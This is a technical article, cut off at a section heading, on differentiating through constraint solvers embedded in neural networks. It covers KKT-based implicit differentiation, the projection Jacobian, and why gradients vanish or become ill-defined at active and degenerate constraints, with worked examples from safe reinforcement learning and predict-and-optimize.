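# Gradient failures when constraint solvers are embedded in trained models

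## How a constraint solver is built into a trained model

An optimization layer is a part of a machine-learning model that takes inputs defining an optimization problem, runs a solver, and returns the solution. Ordinary neural network layers instead apply a fixed formula, such as a matrix multiplication, to their inputs. For example, a drone's controller can end in an optimization layer that takes the network's proposed motor commands and returns the closest commands within the drone's safety limits. Designers use these layers because a solver satisfies its constraints on every input, up to numerical tolerance, whereas a network that has only learned to stay within a limit will sometimes exceed it.

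Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss, a measure of how bad that output is, would change with each weight. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, so it needs every layer's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. An optimization layer computes the solution map, the function that takes a problem's inputs to its solution. This function rarely has a formula, but at most points it has a derivative that a short calculation can find. However, the derivative can also be zero, fail to exist or depend on an arbitrary choice, and training may then stall even though the layer's output is correct.

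### A filtered action and a predicted cost

Two uses of optimization layers cover most of the ground. One comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy (here a neural network) maps the state of a system to an action and learns from rewards. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study policies with a safety filter, a module that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Their filter is a projection:

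Φ(x, u) = the action ũ that minimizes ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

Here x is the state, u the action that the policy proposes and s the list of safety constraints. The solver returns a safe proposal unchanged and moves an unsafe one to the nearest point on the boundary of the safe set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls this "boundary projection". Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, so that the nearest point is unique. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly build safe sets as convex inner approximations.

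If the filter is part of the policy, the training gradient is the product of three factors: how fast the estimated long-run reward changes with the safe action, how fast the safe action changes with the proposed action, and how fast the proposed action changes with the weights.

The other use goes by the name "predict and optimize". Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, consider a decision x, chosen from a feasible set C, whose value f(x, w) depends on parameters w that nobody knows yet. A network predicts ŵ from data at hand, and a solver picks the decision x(ŵ) that would be best if the prediction were true. The obvious way to train the network is to shrink its prediction error. Predict and optimize trains it on −f(x(ŵ), w) instead, the true value of the resulting decision with its sign reversed, because some errors of prediction cost nothing and others ruin the plan.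 The chain rule again has three factors:

∇f(x(ŵ), w) · ∂x(ŵ)/∂ŵ · ∂ŵ/∂θ

with θ for the network's weights. In both uses standard software supplies the outer factors. The middle one is the Jacobian of a solution map.

### The quadratic program and its multipliers

Most of the theory is visible in the quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ½ zᵀQz + qᵀz over z, subject to Ez = f and Gz ≤ h

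The vector z holds n decision variables. The symmetric matrix Q sets the curvature of the objective, and q sets its linear costs. E and f define the equality constraints, and G and h define the inequality constraints. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) puts this problem inside neural networks and lets any of these six parameters depend on the previous layer. Projecting a proposed action u onto a set with flat sides is a special case. Expanding ½‖z − u‖² gives ½zᵀz − uᵀz plus a constant, so Q is the identity matrix and q = −u. The proposed action therefore enters the problem through q, just as a predicted cost would.

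A solution of a convex quadratic program comes with multipliers, one number per constraint, that measure how hard each constraint pushes on it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions link the two. With ν for the multipliers of the equalities and λ for those of the inequalities, they require

Qz + q + Eᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0

Ez = f, Gz ≤ h, λ ≥ 0

λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i

The top line is a balance of forces in which the objective pulls z downhill and the constraints push back at right angles to their boundaries. The last line means that an inequality can push only if z is on its boundary. An inequality is active if it holds with equality at the solution, and the active set is the list of active inequalities.

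*A General and Streamlined Differentiable Optimization Framework* (Rosemberg, Dias Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two power plants have to meet a demand of 100 units. Producing g₁ units at the first plant costs 20g₁ + 0.2g₁², and producing g₂ units at the second costs 30g₂ + 0.1g₂². Their capacities are 150 and 80, and each unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. The cheapest plan runs both plants at 50, because one more unit then costs 40 at either of them (20 + 0.4 × 50 and 30 + 0.2 × 50). The multiplier on the demand equation therefore has size 40. Neither plant is at capacity, so both capacity multipliers are zero. Unmet demand is at its lower limit of zero, so that limit is an active constraint, with a multiplier of 1,000 − 40 = 960.

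### Implicit differentiation

The KKT conditions relate the solution z to the problem's data without giving a formula for z. If the data change slightly and the solution changes with them, the equations must still hold, so both sides of each equation must change by the same amount. Implicit differentiation uses this fact to find the derivative of z with respect to the data.

Suppose the change is small enough to leave the active set as it is. The inactive inequalities then have no influence and drop out, while the active ones behave like equations. Let A be the matrix that stacks the rows of E on the active rows of G, let b hold the matching right-hand sides and μ the matching multipliers. Near the solution, what remains of the KKT conditions is

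Qz + q + Aᵀμ = 0

Az = b

Now change q by dq and b by db. The solution and multipliers respond by dz and dμ, which satisfy

Q dz + Aᵀ dμ = −dq

A dz = db

This is one linear system with as many equations as unknowns, and the forward pass has already fixed all its coefficients. If Q and A also depend on the inputs, the right side gains the known terms −dQ z − dAᵀ μ in the upper line and −dA z in the lower, while the left side stays the same.

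In the two-plant example, suppose the predicted linear cost of the first plant rises from 20 to 20 + ε. The marginal costs must stay equal, so 0.4 dg₁ + ε = 0.2 dg₂, and output must still meet demand, so dg₁ + dg₂ = 0. Solving these equations gives dg₁ = −5ε/3. Each extra unit of predicted cost therefore moves about 1.67 units of output from the first plant to the second, and this number is an entry of the Jacobian that a cost-predicting network would use in training.

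Amos and Kolter reached the derivative by a slightly longer road. They kept every inequality and differentiated the product in the last KKT condition. Writing sᵢ for (Gz − h)ᵢ, this gives

λᵢ dsᵢ + sᵢ dλᵢ = 0

For an inactive constraint, λᵢ is zero and sᵢ is not, so dλᵢ = 0 and the constraint still has no effect on the solution. For an active constraint with a positive multiplier, sᵢ is zero, so dsᵢ = 0 and the solution stays on the boundary. The large system therefore contains the small one. The method in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Magoon, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes the solution from any solver, identifies the active set from it and solves only the small system, which is symmetric and, in the paper's experiments, often much less sensitive to rounding error.

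Training never needs the whole Jacobian, only its product with the loss gradient v that arrives from the layer above. One more solve with the same matrix gives it:

Q p + Aᵀ r = v

A p = 0

The gradient of the loss with respect to q is then −p, and with respect to b it is r. The number of solves does not depend on the number of parameters. Amos and Kolter's solver is an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the feasible set. At each iteration, it factorizes a matrix almost identical to the one needed for the backward pass. Factorizing takes time cubic in the problem size, but reusing the factors takes only quadratic time, so the backward pass adds little computation time.

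### What makes the linear system solvable

The calculation assumed that the system has exactly one solution and that the active set does not change. Anthony Fiacco found conditions under which both hold. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming*, Pacaud (2025) separates what each condition contributes.

- The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) requires the gradients of the active constraints, here the rows of A, to be linearly independent. It makes the multipliers unique. If two active constraints had the same gradient, they could share the push between them in any proportion.
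- The second-order condition requires positive curvature, dᵀQd > 0, in every direction d ≠ 0 that the active constraints leave free. It isolates the solution. Along a flat free direction z could slide at no cost.
- Strict complementarity requires every active inequality to have a positive multiplier. It keeps the active set fixed under small changes of the data. An active constraint with multiplier zero is weakly active: the solution touches it without leaning on it, and a nudge one way may detach the solution while a nudge the other way presses it on.

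The first two conditions make the matrix invertible. If (d, m) solves the system with zeros on the right, then Qd + Aᵀm = 0 and Ad = 0. Multiplying the first equation by dᵀ gives dᵀQd = −(Ad)ᵀm = 0, so d = 0 by the curvature condition. The first equation then reduces to Aᵀm = 0, and m = 0 because the rows of A are independent.

Strict complementarity ensures that the reduced equations describe the solution on all sides of the current point. When it fails, some constraint is weakly active, with λᵢ = sᵢ = 0, and its row in Amos and Kolter's larger system reduces to 0 = 0.

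A projection meets the curvature condition automatically, because Q is the identity. Pacaud points out that a regular linear program also meets it, despite having no curvature. Its solution is a corner where n independent constraints are active in n dimensions, which leaves no free direction in which curvature would be needed. A solution is degenerate if any of the conditions fails there. For quadratic programs with positive definite Q and independent equality rows, Amos and Kolter prove that the solution map has an ordinary Jacobian except on a set of parameters of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would hit with probability zero. But training does not draw its parameters at random, and the conditions can fail in practice.

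The method extends to smooth nonlinear problems. Q becomes the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian (the objective plus each constraint times its multiplier), and the rows of A become the gradients of the active constraints at the solution.

### A projection in numbers

Take two motors that share a power budget. An action is a pair (u₁, u₂), and it is safe if u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, so the safe set is a half-plane. The KKT conditions of the projection are

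z₁ − u₁ + λ = 0 and z₂ − u₂ + λ = 0

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, λ ≥ 0, λ(z₁ + z₂ − 1) = 0

If the policy proposes (0.2, 0.3), the sum is 0.5, so the constraint is inactive, λ = 0, and the filter returns the proposal as is. Slightly different proposals would also be returned as is, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and a loss gradient passes through the layer unchanged.

Now let the policy propose (0.9, 0.7), which exceeds the budget by 0.6. The filter takes the excess off both motors equally: λ = 0.3 and z = (0.6, 0.4). The constraint is active with a positive multiplier, its single gradient (1, 1) is trivially independent, and the curvature is that of the identity matrix, so the point is regular. Differentiating gives

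dz₁ + dλ = du₁, dz₂ + dλ = du₂, dz₁ + dz₂ = 0

Adding the first two equations and using the third yields dλ = ½(du₁ + du₂), and therefore

dz₁ = ½(du₁ − du₂) and dz₂ = ½(du₂ − du₁)

The Jacobian has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere. This matches a direct calculation, in which raising the first proposal from 0.9 to 1.0 moves the filtered action from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.65, 0.35). The first component rises and the second falls by half the change in the proposal.

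The same steps work for any number of flat constraints. With Q = I, dq = −du and db = 0, the linear system is dz + Aᵀdμ = du and A dz = 0. Multiplying the first equation by A removes dz and leaves AAᵀdμ = A du. LICQ makes AAᵀ invertible, so dμ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹A du, and substituting back gives dz = J du with

J = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

For the two motors, A is the row (1, 1) and AAᵀ is 2, so the formula gives the matrix just found. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same expression from the KKT conditions and identifies it as an orthogonal projection matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. The matrix keeps movement along the active boundary and removes movement perpendicular to it, so the Jacobian's rank drops by one for each independent active constraint.

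The formula contains A but neither u nor z, so the Jacobian stays the same as long as the active set does. *BIG Hype* (2023), a work on games with a leader and many followers, relies on this property. The projection is piecewise affine, and its output is continuous, but its derivative jumps where two pieces meet. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026), a study of inventory policies, notes that a projection onto a convex set never moves two outputs further apart than their inputs were, with or without regularity, so a gradient can shrink but not grow as it passes back through the layer.

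That study uses a second Jacobian for layers whose limits depend on the model. If the right-hand sides of the active constraints change by db while the proposal stays fixed, the solution moves by Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹db. Raising the motors' budget from 1 to 1.1 shifts the filtered action from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.65, 0.45). This movement is perpendicular to the boundary, a direction in which the first Jacobian gives no movement.

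The pattern of zeros and ones is exact only where the active constraints are flat, although Veviurko and colleagues state it for convex feasible sets in general. When a proposal u outside a disc of radius 1 is projected onto the disc, the surviving direction is scaled by 1/‖u‖ instead of 1, because a proposal farther from the disc must move farther to shift its nearest point by the same amount. The deleted direction still has a factor of zero.

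### Differentiating through the iterations instead

Unrolling is a more direct way to differentiate through a solver. Most solvers repeat a simple update until the answer converges, and each update is an ordinary computation. Unrolling treats these updates as extra layers and backpropagates through all of them. It does not need a KKT system or the implicit function theorem, with its regularity conditions.

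Derivatives from unrolling can be inaccurate after a finite number of steps. For example, the minimizer of ½θz² − z is z = 1/θ, so its true derivative with respect to θ is −1 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from z = 0 with step size ½ reaches z ≈ 0.999 after ten steps, an error of about 0.001. Differentiating through those ten steps gives about −0.989, an error eleven times as large. Implicit differentiation at the same inexact z uses the optimality condition θz − 1 = 0, which gives dz/dθ = −z/θ ≈ −0.999, so its only error comes from the error in z. Pacaud reports that, in general, unrolled derivatives converge more slowly than the solution.

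Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, add the practical objection that an unrolled derivative has to be rewritten for each algorithm, whereas implicit differentiation uses only the solution and works with any solver that finds it. Amos and Kolter also decided against unrolling because it makes the network much larger and because iterative methods for constrained problems often contain a projection step that is hard to differentiate.

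Implicit differentiation requires an accurate and regular solution. It can also be applied to conditions other than the KKT equations. For projections onto polyhedra, *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes switching to the dual problem, whose unknowns are the multipliers, and differentiating the condition that another projected gradient step would leave the dual solution unchanged.

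### From sensitivity theory to software

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. Fiacco published his theorem in 1976 as part of a theory of how the solution of an optimization problem changes with the problem's data. Over the next two decades, researchers weakened his conditions, and engineers used the results in fields such as model predictive control, where a controller solves a new optimization problem at every time step.

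*OptNet* brought the theory into deep learning in 2017. Training processes examples in batches, but commercial solvers of the time handled quadratic programs one at a time, so Amos and Kolter wrote qpth, a solver that runs a whole batch on a graphics processor. It solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds on average, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. In their best-known experiment, the layer had to learn its constraints from 9,000 solved 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, without being given the rules. It learned most of the rules within three passes over the data and did well on new puzzles, while a convolutional network overfitted. The computation needed for an exact solve grows with the cube of the problem size, which they estimated limits the method to somewhat under 1,000 dimensions.

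Users of such layers still had to convert their problems into a rigid standard form by hand. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues automated this step with the library cvxpylayers, which accepts problems written in CVXPY, a Python language for convex optimization. Their method has three steps. First, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the user's parameters into the data of a cone program, a standard form that covers quadratic programs and many other problems. A solver then solves the cone program, and a second affine map converts its solution into the answer to the original problem. The affine maps have constant derivatives, so only the cone program needs implicit differentiation. Agrawal and colleagues guaranteed this structure by restricting how parameters may enter a problem, using a set of rules they called "disciplined parametrized programming". According to *CVXPY 1.9* (Zhang,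 Nobel and colleagues, 2026), these rules still underlie both cvxpylayers and the code generator CVXPYgen. CVXPYgen produces dedicated code for a given family of problems, and since 2025 that code can also differentiate linear and quadratic programs (*Code generation for solving and differentiating through convex optimization problems*, 2025).

By 2025 many tools were available. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) compares its method with five others, including cvxpylayers, qpth and dQP. Magoon and colleagues' dQP package connects to more than 15 solvers. Rosemberg and colleagues extended DiffOpt.jl, a Julia package, to smooth nonconvex problems, where it differentiates the KKT conditions at whatever local optimum the solver returns. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) also lists Theseus, a library for nonlinear least-squares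 problems in robotics and vision.

The newest work is mostly about speed. CVXPYlayers' *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU* explains that the library has been able to run on graphics processors since version 1.0, and that it can return the multipliers along with the solution. It recommends the solver Moreau, a commercial product according to CVXPY's *Related Projects*, and offers the open-source CuClarabel as an alternative. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (November 2026) reported a layer that solves and differentiates a quadratic program with problem size 5,000 in 25.8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, with the backward pass taking roughly one millisecond of that. CVXPYlayers took 3.55 seconds, and the two sets of portfolio weights differed by a relative error of about 10⁻⁵.

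## Why gradients vanish when constraints are active

An exact derivative that is quick to compute is still of little use for training if it is zero. This can happen even at regular points, where LICQ, the curvature condition and strict complementarity all hold.

Suppose that the feasible set is fixed and that the network's prediction ŵ enters only the objective. At the solution x̂, each active constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 has a normal nᵢ, the gradient of gᵢ, which points out of the feasible set. Under strict complementarity, these constraints stay active when ŵ changes slightly. The solution can move along the boundary, but it cannot move outward, because that would violate a constraint, or inward, because that would worsen the predicted objective. If the true objective would improve only by an inward move, the gradient that reaches ŵ through the layer's Jacobian is therefore zero.

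### The zero-gradient theorem

Veviurko and colleagues turn this picture into a proof. Change the prediction by a small step t in some direction, and let d be the rate at which the solution moves. The value of gᵢ then changes by t nᵢᵀd plus smaller terms. The new solution is feasible too, so nᵢᵀd cannot be positive. If it were negative, the solution would leave the constraint, and the KKT conditions would make the multiplier zero for every small t > 0. But the multiplier was positive at t = 0 and changes continuously, so this is impossible. Only nᵢᵀd = 0 remains. Since the direction was arbitrary, the Jacobian J = ∂x(ŵ)/∂ŵ satisfies

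nᵢᵀJ = 0 for every active constraint i

For quadratic programs, the same fact appears in the linear system for the derivatives, where the lower row is A dz = 0 when the limits stay fixed.

A shorter argument gives the same result. As a function of the prediction ŵ, gᵢ(x(ŵ)) never exceeds zero, because the solver always returns a feasible point. It equals zero at the current prediction, so it is at a maximum there and its derivative, nᵢᵀJ, must be zero. This argument requires only feasibility and differentiability, so a better solver would not avoid the problem. Any differentiable layer that keeps its output inside a fixed set loses the gradient in some direction wherever an input that can vary freely puts the output on the boundary.

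The theorem follows from the chain rule, in which the gradient of the true objective, ∇f(x̂, w), multiplies J. Suppose that this gradient lies in the span of the active normals:

∇f(x̂, w) = Σ cᵢnᵢ for some numbers cᵢ

Then ∇f(x̂, w)ᵀJ = Σ cᵢ nᵢᵀJ = 0, and the training gradient is zero whatever the network's weights are.

A zero gradient is desirable when x̂ is already optimal, which depends on the signs of the cᵢ. For a concave objective, x̂ is the best decision under the true parameters exactly when ∇f(x̂, w) is a combination of the active normals with no negative coefficient. Veviurko and colleagues call the set of these combinations the gradient cone. The theorem covers the whole span of the normals, so it also applies when some coefficients are negative. A negative cᵢ means that the decision would improve by moving away from constraint i into the feasible set, but J has removed that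 direction.

The true gradient is available during training, so the coefficients are easy to compute as c = (AAᵀ)⁻¹A∇f, where the rows of A are the active normals. If c has a negative entry for an inequality constraint, the stalled sample is not at its optimum, but entries for equality constraints may have either sign at an optimum.

### The best action is inside, but training stays on the boundary

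Take a policy whose action (a₁, a₂) must satisfy a₁ ≤ 1. Let the best action be (0, 0.5), and let the value of an action be −½ times its squared distance from there. The policy proposes (2, 0.5), and the filter returns the nearest safe action, (1, 0.5). The constraint is active with multiplier 1, its normal is (1, 0), and the Jacobian is

J = diag(0, 1)

The gradient of the value at (1, 0.5) is (−1, 0), which correctly points toward lowering the first component. Multiplying it by J gives (0, 0), so training stalls at a distance of 1 from the best action. The proposals (1.9, 0.5) and (2.1, 0.5) would also have produced (1, 0.5). The policy would have to lower its first component by more than 1 to change the safe action, but a derivative only measures the effect of very small changes.

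Training itself brings the true gradient exactly into line with a normal. Suppose the policy proposes (2, 0.9), which the filter maps to (1, 0.9). The gradient there is (−1, −0.4), but J passes on only (0, −0.4). Gradient steps therefore lower the second component from 0.9 to 0.5 and leave the first at 2. The remaining gradient is then parallel to the normal, so J removes all of it and the policy gets stuck. As long as the active set stays the same, training moves toward the best point on the current piece of boundary, even if a better one lies inside the feasible region. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a gradient parallel to the normal can keep the optimization stuck indefinitely.

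If we add the constraint a₂ ≤ 1 and the policy proposes (2, 2), the filter returns the corner (1, 1), where both constraints are active with multiplier 1. Their normals, (1, 0) and (0, 1), span the whole plane, so J is the zero matrix. The value's gradient at the corner is (−1, −0.5), but multiplying it by J gives zero, so the policy receives no gradient from this sample. The same would be true for any other objective.

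All proposals with both components above 1 end at that corner. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing" and show that a filter maps every unsafe proposal in the normal cone of a boundary point to that point. The normal cone is the set of outward directions from a boundary point to proposals whose nearest safe action is that point. In two dimensions, it is a ray on a flat side but a full quadrant at this corner, so a policy whose proposals are deep inside the quadrant must change a lot to leave it. All these proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so zero is the correct derivative. A perfect critic (a learned estimate of long-run reward) that receives only the proposals would also be flat there.

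Training can get stuck at a corner even when the best safe action is on the boundary. Suppose the unconstrained optimum is (3, 0.5), so the best safe action is (1, 0.5). At the corner (1, 1), the gradient is (2, −0.5), and its entries are also the coefficients c. The limit on a₁ should stay active and the limit on a₂ should be released, but training cannot release it because J = 0.

### How many directions disappear

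For problems with linear constraints, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) defines k as the number of active inequality constraints plus the p equality constraints. If the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) holds, the solution to an n-dimensional problem can move in only n − k independent directions. When k = n, the solution cannot move, so the Jacobian J is zero.

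A filter can often remove part of the gradient while rarely removing all of it. Suppose that each of ten motor commands must stay between −1 and 1, and that an untrained policy proposes each one independently and uniformly between −2 and 2. Each command then has a 50% chance of exceeding a limit, so the filter removes five of the ten directions on average. It removes all ten in only about one of every 1,024 proposals. The policy can still learn from the commands that stay within the limits, such as the second command in (2, 0.5).

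Curved constraints also shrink the gradient in the directions that survive. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses the unit ball as an example. The factor 1/‖u‖ from the disc applies there too, so a proposal at distance 100 from the center passes back only one hundredth of the remaining gradient, and training may become very slow.

### Linear programs lose everything

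A linear program is the extreme case. Its objective has no curvature, so a unique solution sits at a corner, where the normals of the active constraints span the whole space. The training gradient is therefore zero for every true objective.

Removing the quadratic terms from the two-plant example removes the curvature, so that a unit costs 20 at the first plant and 30 at the second. Demand is still 100, and the capacities are still 150 and 80. The cheapest plan now produces all 100 units at the first plant. If the network raises its predicted cost for that plant from 20 to 21, or even to 29, the plan stays the same. Once the prediction passes 30, output jumps from 0 to 80 units at the second plant and falls to 20 at the first. With the quadratic terms, raising the predicted cost by 1 shifted about 1.67 units of output.

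Suppose the true cost at the first plant is 35. The plan based on a prediction of 20 then costs 3,500, while the best plan costs 20 × 35 + 80 × 30 = 3,100. The regret, which is how much worse a decision is than the best one under the true parameters, is 400. It is 400 for every prediction below 30, so its derivative there is zero, and a network trained on regret receives no signal that its prediction is 15 too low.

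Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes the same geometry for linear programs in general. Each extreme point of the feasible set has its own cone of cost vectors. Predictions inside one cone all give the same decision, and the decision jumps when a prediction crosses into another cone. As a result, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the remaining points, according to *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025). Discrete decisions behave the same way, and *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) notes that researchers typically treat the solution map in such problems as piecewise constant.

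Because of this, people who train models through linear programs have long looked for substitutes for the true derivative, but for nonlinear convex problems they commonly used the exact derivative. Veviurko (2025) says in the dissertation *Optimization under Uncertainty through Problem Reformulations* that earlier work had identified the zero-gradient issue only in the linear case. That is fair for predict and optimize, but research on safety filters had already encountered the issue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) includes a projection matrix in its policy gradient that removes the normal directions. The corner at (1, 1) also belonged to a quadratic program, so curvature in the objective does not guarantee a useful gradient.

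### When other samples and noise help

The theorem applies to a single sample, but training sums gradients over many. A sample with J = 0 adds nothing to the sum, but gradients from other samples may still change the shared weights, which also changes this sample's proposal.

Suppose a policy with a single weight θ proposes the action θs in state s, and a filter clips any action above 1 to 1. The best weight is 0.4, and the training set contains the states 2 and 0.5. If θ starts at 1, the proposals are 2 and 0.5. The filter clips the first, so that sample has no gradient. The second is within the limit but above its best action of 0.2, so its gradient lowers θ. Once θ falls below 0.5, the first proposal is also within the limit, and its sample contributes a gradient too. If θ starts at 3, the proposals are 6 and 1.5. The filter clips both, so the total gradient is zero and training never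 changes θ.

Shared weights can therefore free a stuck sample only if some other sample still has a gradient, and the resulting update may not move the stuck sample in the right direction. In this example both samples needed a smaller θ, but in a large network an update that helps one state may push the proposal for another further outside the feasible region. Optimizer momentum may carry the weights across a flat region, but only if an earlier gradient set them moving. These are deductions from the chain rule, and they don't establish how often real training runs get stuck.

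Exploration noise can also keep the gradient from vanishing. A stochastic policy samples its proposals, and its usual gradient estimate weights the returns by the derivative of each proposal's log-probability, so the estimate does not contain J. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the vanishing gradient does not apply to such policies. This is true of the formula, but the estimate is informative only when proposals lead to different returns. With a mean proposal of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and the limit a ≤ 1, about 2.3% of proposals fall below the limit and provide returns for smaller actions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one in a million do. The rest all become the action 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* illustrates this effect for a normal distribution projected onto a circle. If every sampled proposal becomes the same action, the expected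 gradient is zero again. This reasoning, also based on the formula, suggests that noise helps much more near the boundary than far outside it.

### What experiments have measured

*Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) provides the most direct test. It trains networks whose predictions then go through a repair step, a damped, linearized projection toward the feasible set. The damping preserves a little of the gradient component normal to the constraint. For one constraint whose gradient has length σ, the share preserved is λ/(σ² + λ), where λ is the damping. The paper sets λ to one thousandth of the squared violation, so about 0.1% survives when σ = 1 and the violation is 1.

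Aebersold and colleagues used a toy problem with two variables and two equality constraints, which are the same for every sample. The feasible points are isolated, so a prediction at one of them can't move in any direction and stay feasible. Because the constraints are shared, gradients from other samples don't supply the missing directions. A network whose prediction is near one feasible point therefore has to jump to reach a better one. When they evaluated the objective at the repaired prediction and sent its gradient back through the repair step, the network stayed near its starting point for all 5,000 epochs. When they evaluated the objective at the raw prediction instead, the gradient was about four orders of magnitude larger and the network trained normally.

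In another run, they started with the raw prediction and switched to the repaired one halfway. Performance held up after the switch, and they conclude that the failure is specific to early training. The run shows that missing directions do no harm once the network has reached a good solution, but it is weaker evidence about whether training could still have corrected a bad one at that stage. They also suspect that similar methods avoid the problem by turning on projection only after a warm-up, but they did not test this.

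The toy problem is built to be hard, but moving the objective from the raw to the repaired prediction also worsened results on their six larger synthetic benchmarks, where the best possible objective is zero. On the worst benchmark, the average objective over ten runs rose from 0.08 to 0.84. The standard deviation was 0.79, so some runs were affected far more than others. Aebersold and colleagues hypothesize that the blocked gradient caused this, and the toy problem makes that explanation plausible.

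A control problem with one learned weight gives less clear evidence of the same effect. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) trains the weight that a model predictive controller puts on following a reference, which the control limit keeps it from reaching. Because this is the only learned weight, changes to other weights cannot free it if it gets stuck. With hard limits, gradient descent stalled from starting values of 0.1 and 10. It reached the best value, 1.1, from both starts only after enough smoothing. The paper attributes the stall to kinks in the loss where the active set changes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of zero gradients. The portfolio experiments of Veviurko and colleagues do not isolate it either. Gradients from exact Jacobians shrank quickly during training in those experiments, but gradients also shrink when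 training succeeds.

By contrast, *Pinet* (2025) found a benefit from training through an orthogonal projection layer. It compared a network trained this way with one trained without constraints and given the same layer only afterward. Both satisfied the constraints equally well, but the network trained through the projection had about one tenth of the other's relative suboptimality, the gap between its objective value and the best possible one. The surviving gradient directions evidently carried useful information there. This is compatible with the results of Aebersold and colleagues, because the two comparisons have different baselines. The weaker network in *Pinet* learned nothing about the constraints, whereas the better one in *Only Project Once* got its objective gradient at the raw prediction and was trained with penalties that kept that prediction close to the feasible set.

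## Degenerate constraints and solutions that are not unique

At a degenerate point, the linear system for the derivative may have no unique answer, and software can report the same singular matrix for different reasons. The solution may lie on a constraint whose multiplier is zero, in which case the solution has one derivative on each side of that point. Two constraints may duplicate each other, which often leaves the solution's derivative intact. Or the problem may have several optimal solutions, so there is no single one to differentiate.

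### A constraint that the solution only touches

Consider a filter that returns the number z ≤ 1 closest to a proposal u. Its output is z = min(u, 1), and the multiplier is λ = max(u − 1, 0). If the proposal is exactly 1, the constraint is active but its multiplier is zero, so it is weakly active. Lowering the proposal lowers the output by the same amount, while raising it changes nothing. The derivative is therefore 1 on the left and 0 on the right. In Amos and Kolter's larger system, the equations for this filter are

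dz + dλ = du

λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0

At u = 1 the lower one drops out, so every value of dz is allowed.

A directional derivative still exists. It is the rate at which the solution x(p) moves when the inputs p move in one chosen direction h:

x′(p; h) = limit of (x(p + th) − x(p)) / t as t falls to zero

For the filter, the directional derivative along h is min(h, 0). Unlike an ordinary derivative, it is not linear in h, since a step of +1 gives 0 and a step of −1 gives −1.

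Pacaud credits Jittorntrum with a theorem that covers such points. It requires LICQ and a stronger curvature condition, under which curvature must be positive in every direction that the constraints with positive multipliers leave free. This condition ignores weakly active constraints because the solution may leave them. The solution then has a directional derivative in every direction, which can be computed by solving a small quadratic program whose unknown d is the solution's rate of change. The program treats constraints as the linear system does, except that weakly active ones become inequalities. For the filter, the program minimizes ½d² − hd subject to d ≤ 0, and its solution is min(h, 0), as expected. When no constraint is weakly active, only equations remain, and the program reduces to the usual linear system.

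Stechlinski, Jäschke and Barton, in *Generalized Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Programs using a Sequence of Quadratic Programs*, work through an example in which the inputs p₁ and p₂ enter both the objective and the limits:

minimize x₁² + x₂² + 2(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂) + x₂

subject to x₁ ≥ p₁, x₂ ≥ p₂ + 0.5 and 2x₁² + x₂ ≤ 10

Without constraints the best point would be x₁ = −p₁ and x₂ = −(p₂ + 0.5). The lower limits raise each coordinate to p₁ or p₂ + 0.5 if that is larger, so for small inputs the solution is (|p₁|, |p₂ + 0.5|). At p = (0, 0) it is (0, 0.5). The limit on x₁ then has multiplier 0 and the limit on x₂ has multiplier 2. The auxiliary program is

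minimize d₁² + d₂² + 2(h₁d₁ + h₂d₂) subject to d₁ ≥ h₁ and d₂ = h₂

with solution (|h₁|, h₂). For slightly positive p₁ the Jacobian is diag(1, 1), and for slightly negative p₁ it is diag(−1, 1). Software that settles for one of the two at p₁ = 0 is therefore choosing the sign of a gradient entry. For the filter, whose feasible set is fixed, the choice is only between 1 and 0.

Backpropagation needs one matrix that works for all directions, and assembling that matrix from directional derivatives along the coordinate axes is risky. Stechlinski and colleagues show this with the function |x₁ − x₂| at the origin. Raising either coordinate alone increases the function at rate 1, so the assembled row is (1, 1). That row gives a rate of 2 when both coordinates rise together, but the function does not change in that direction. At nearby points where x₁ ≠ x₂, the derivative is either (1, −1) or (−1,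 1). Their method produces a valid generalized derivative by solving a sequence of auxiliary programs, each of which inherits its active set from the one before.

### The same constraint listed twice

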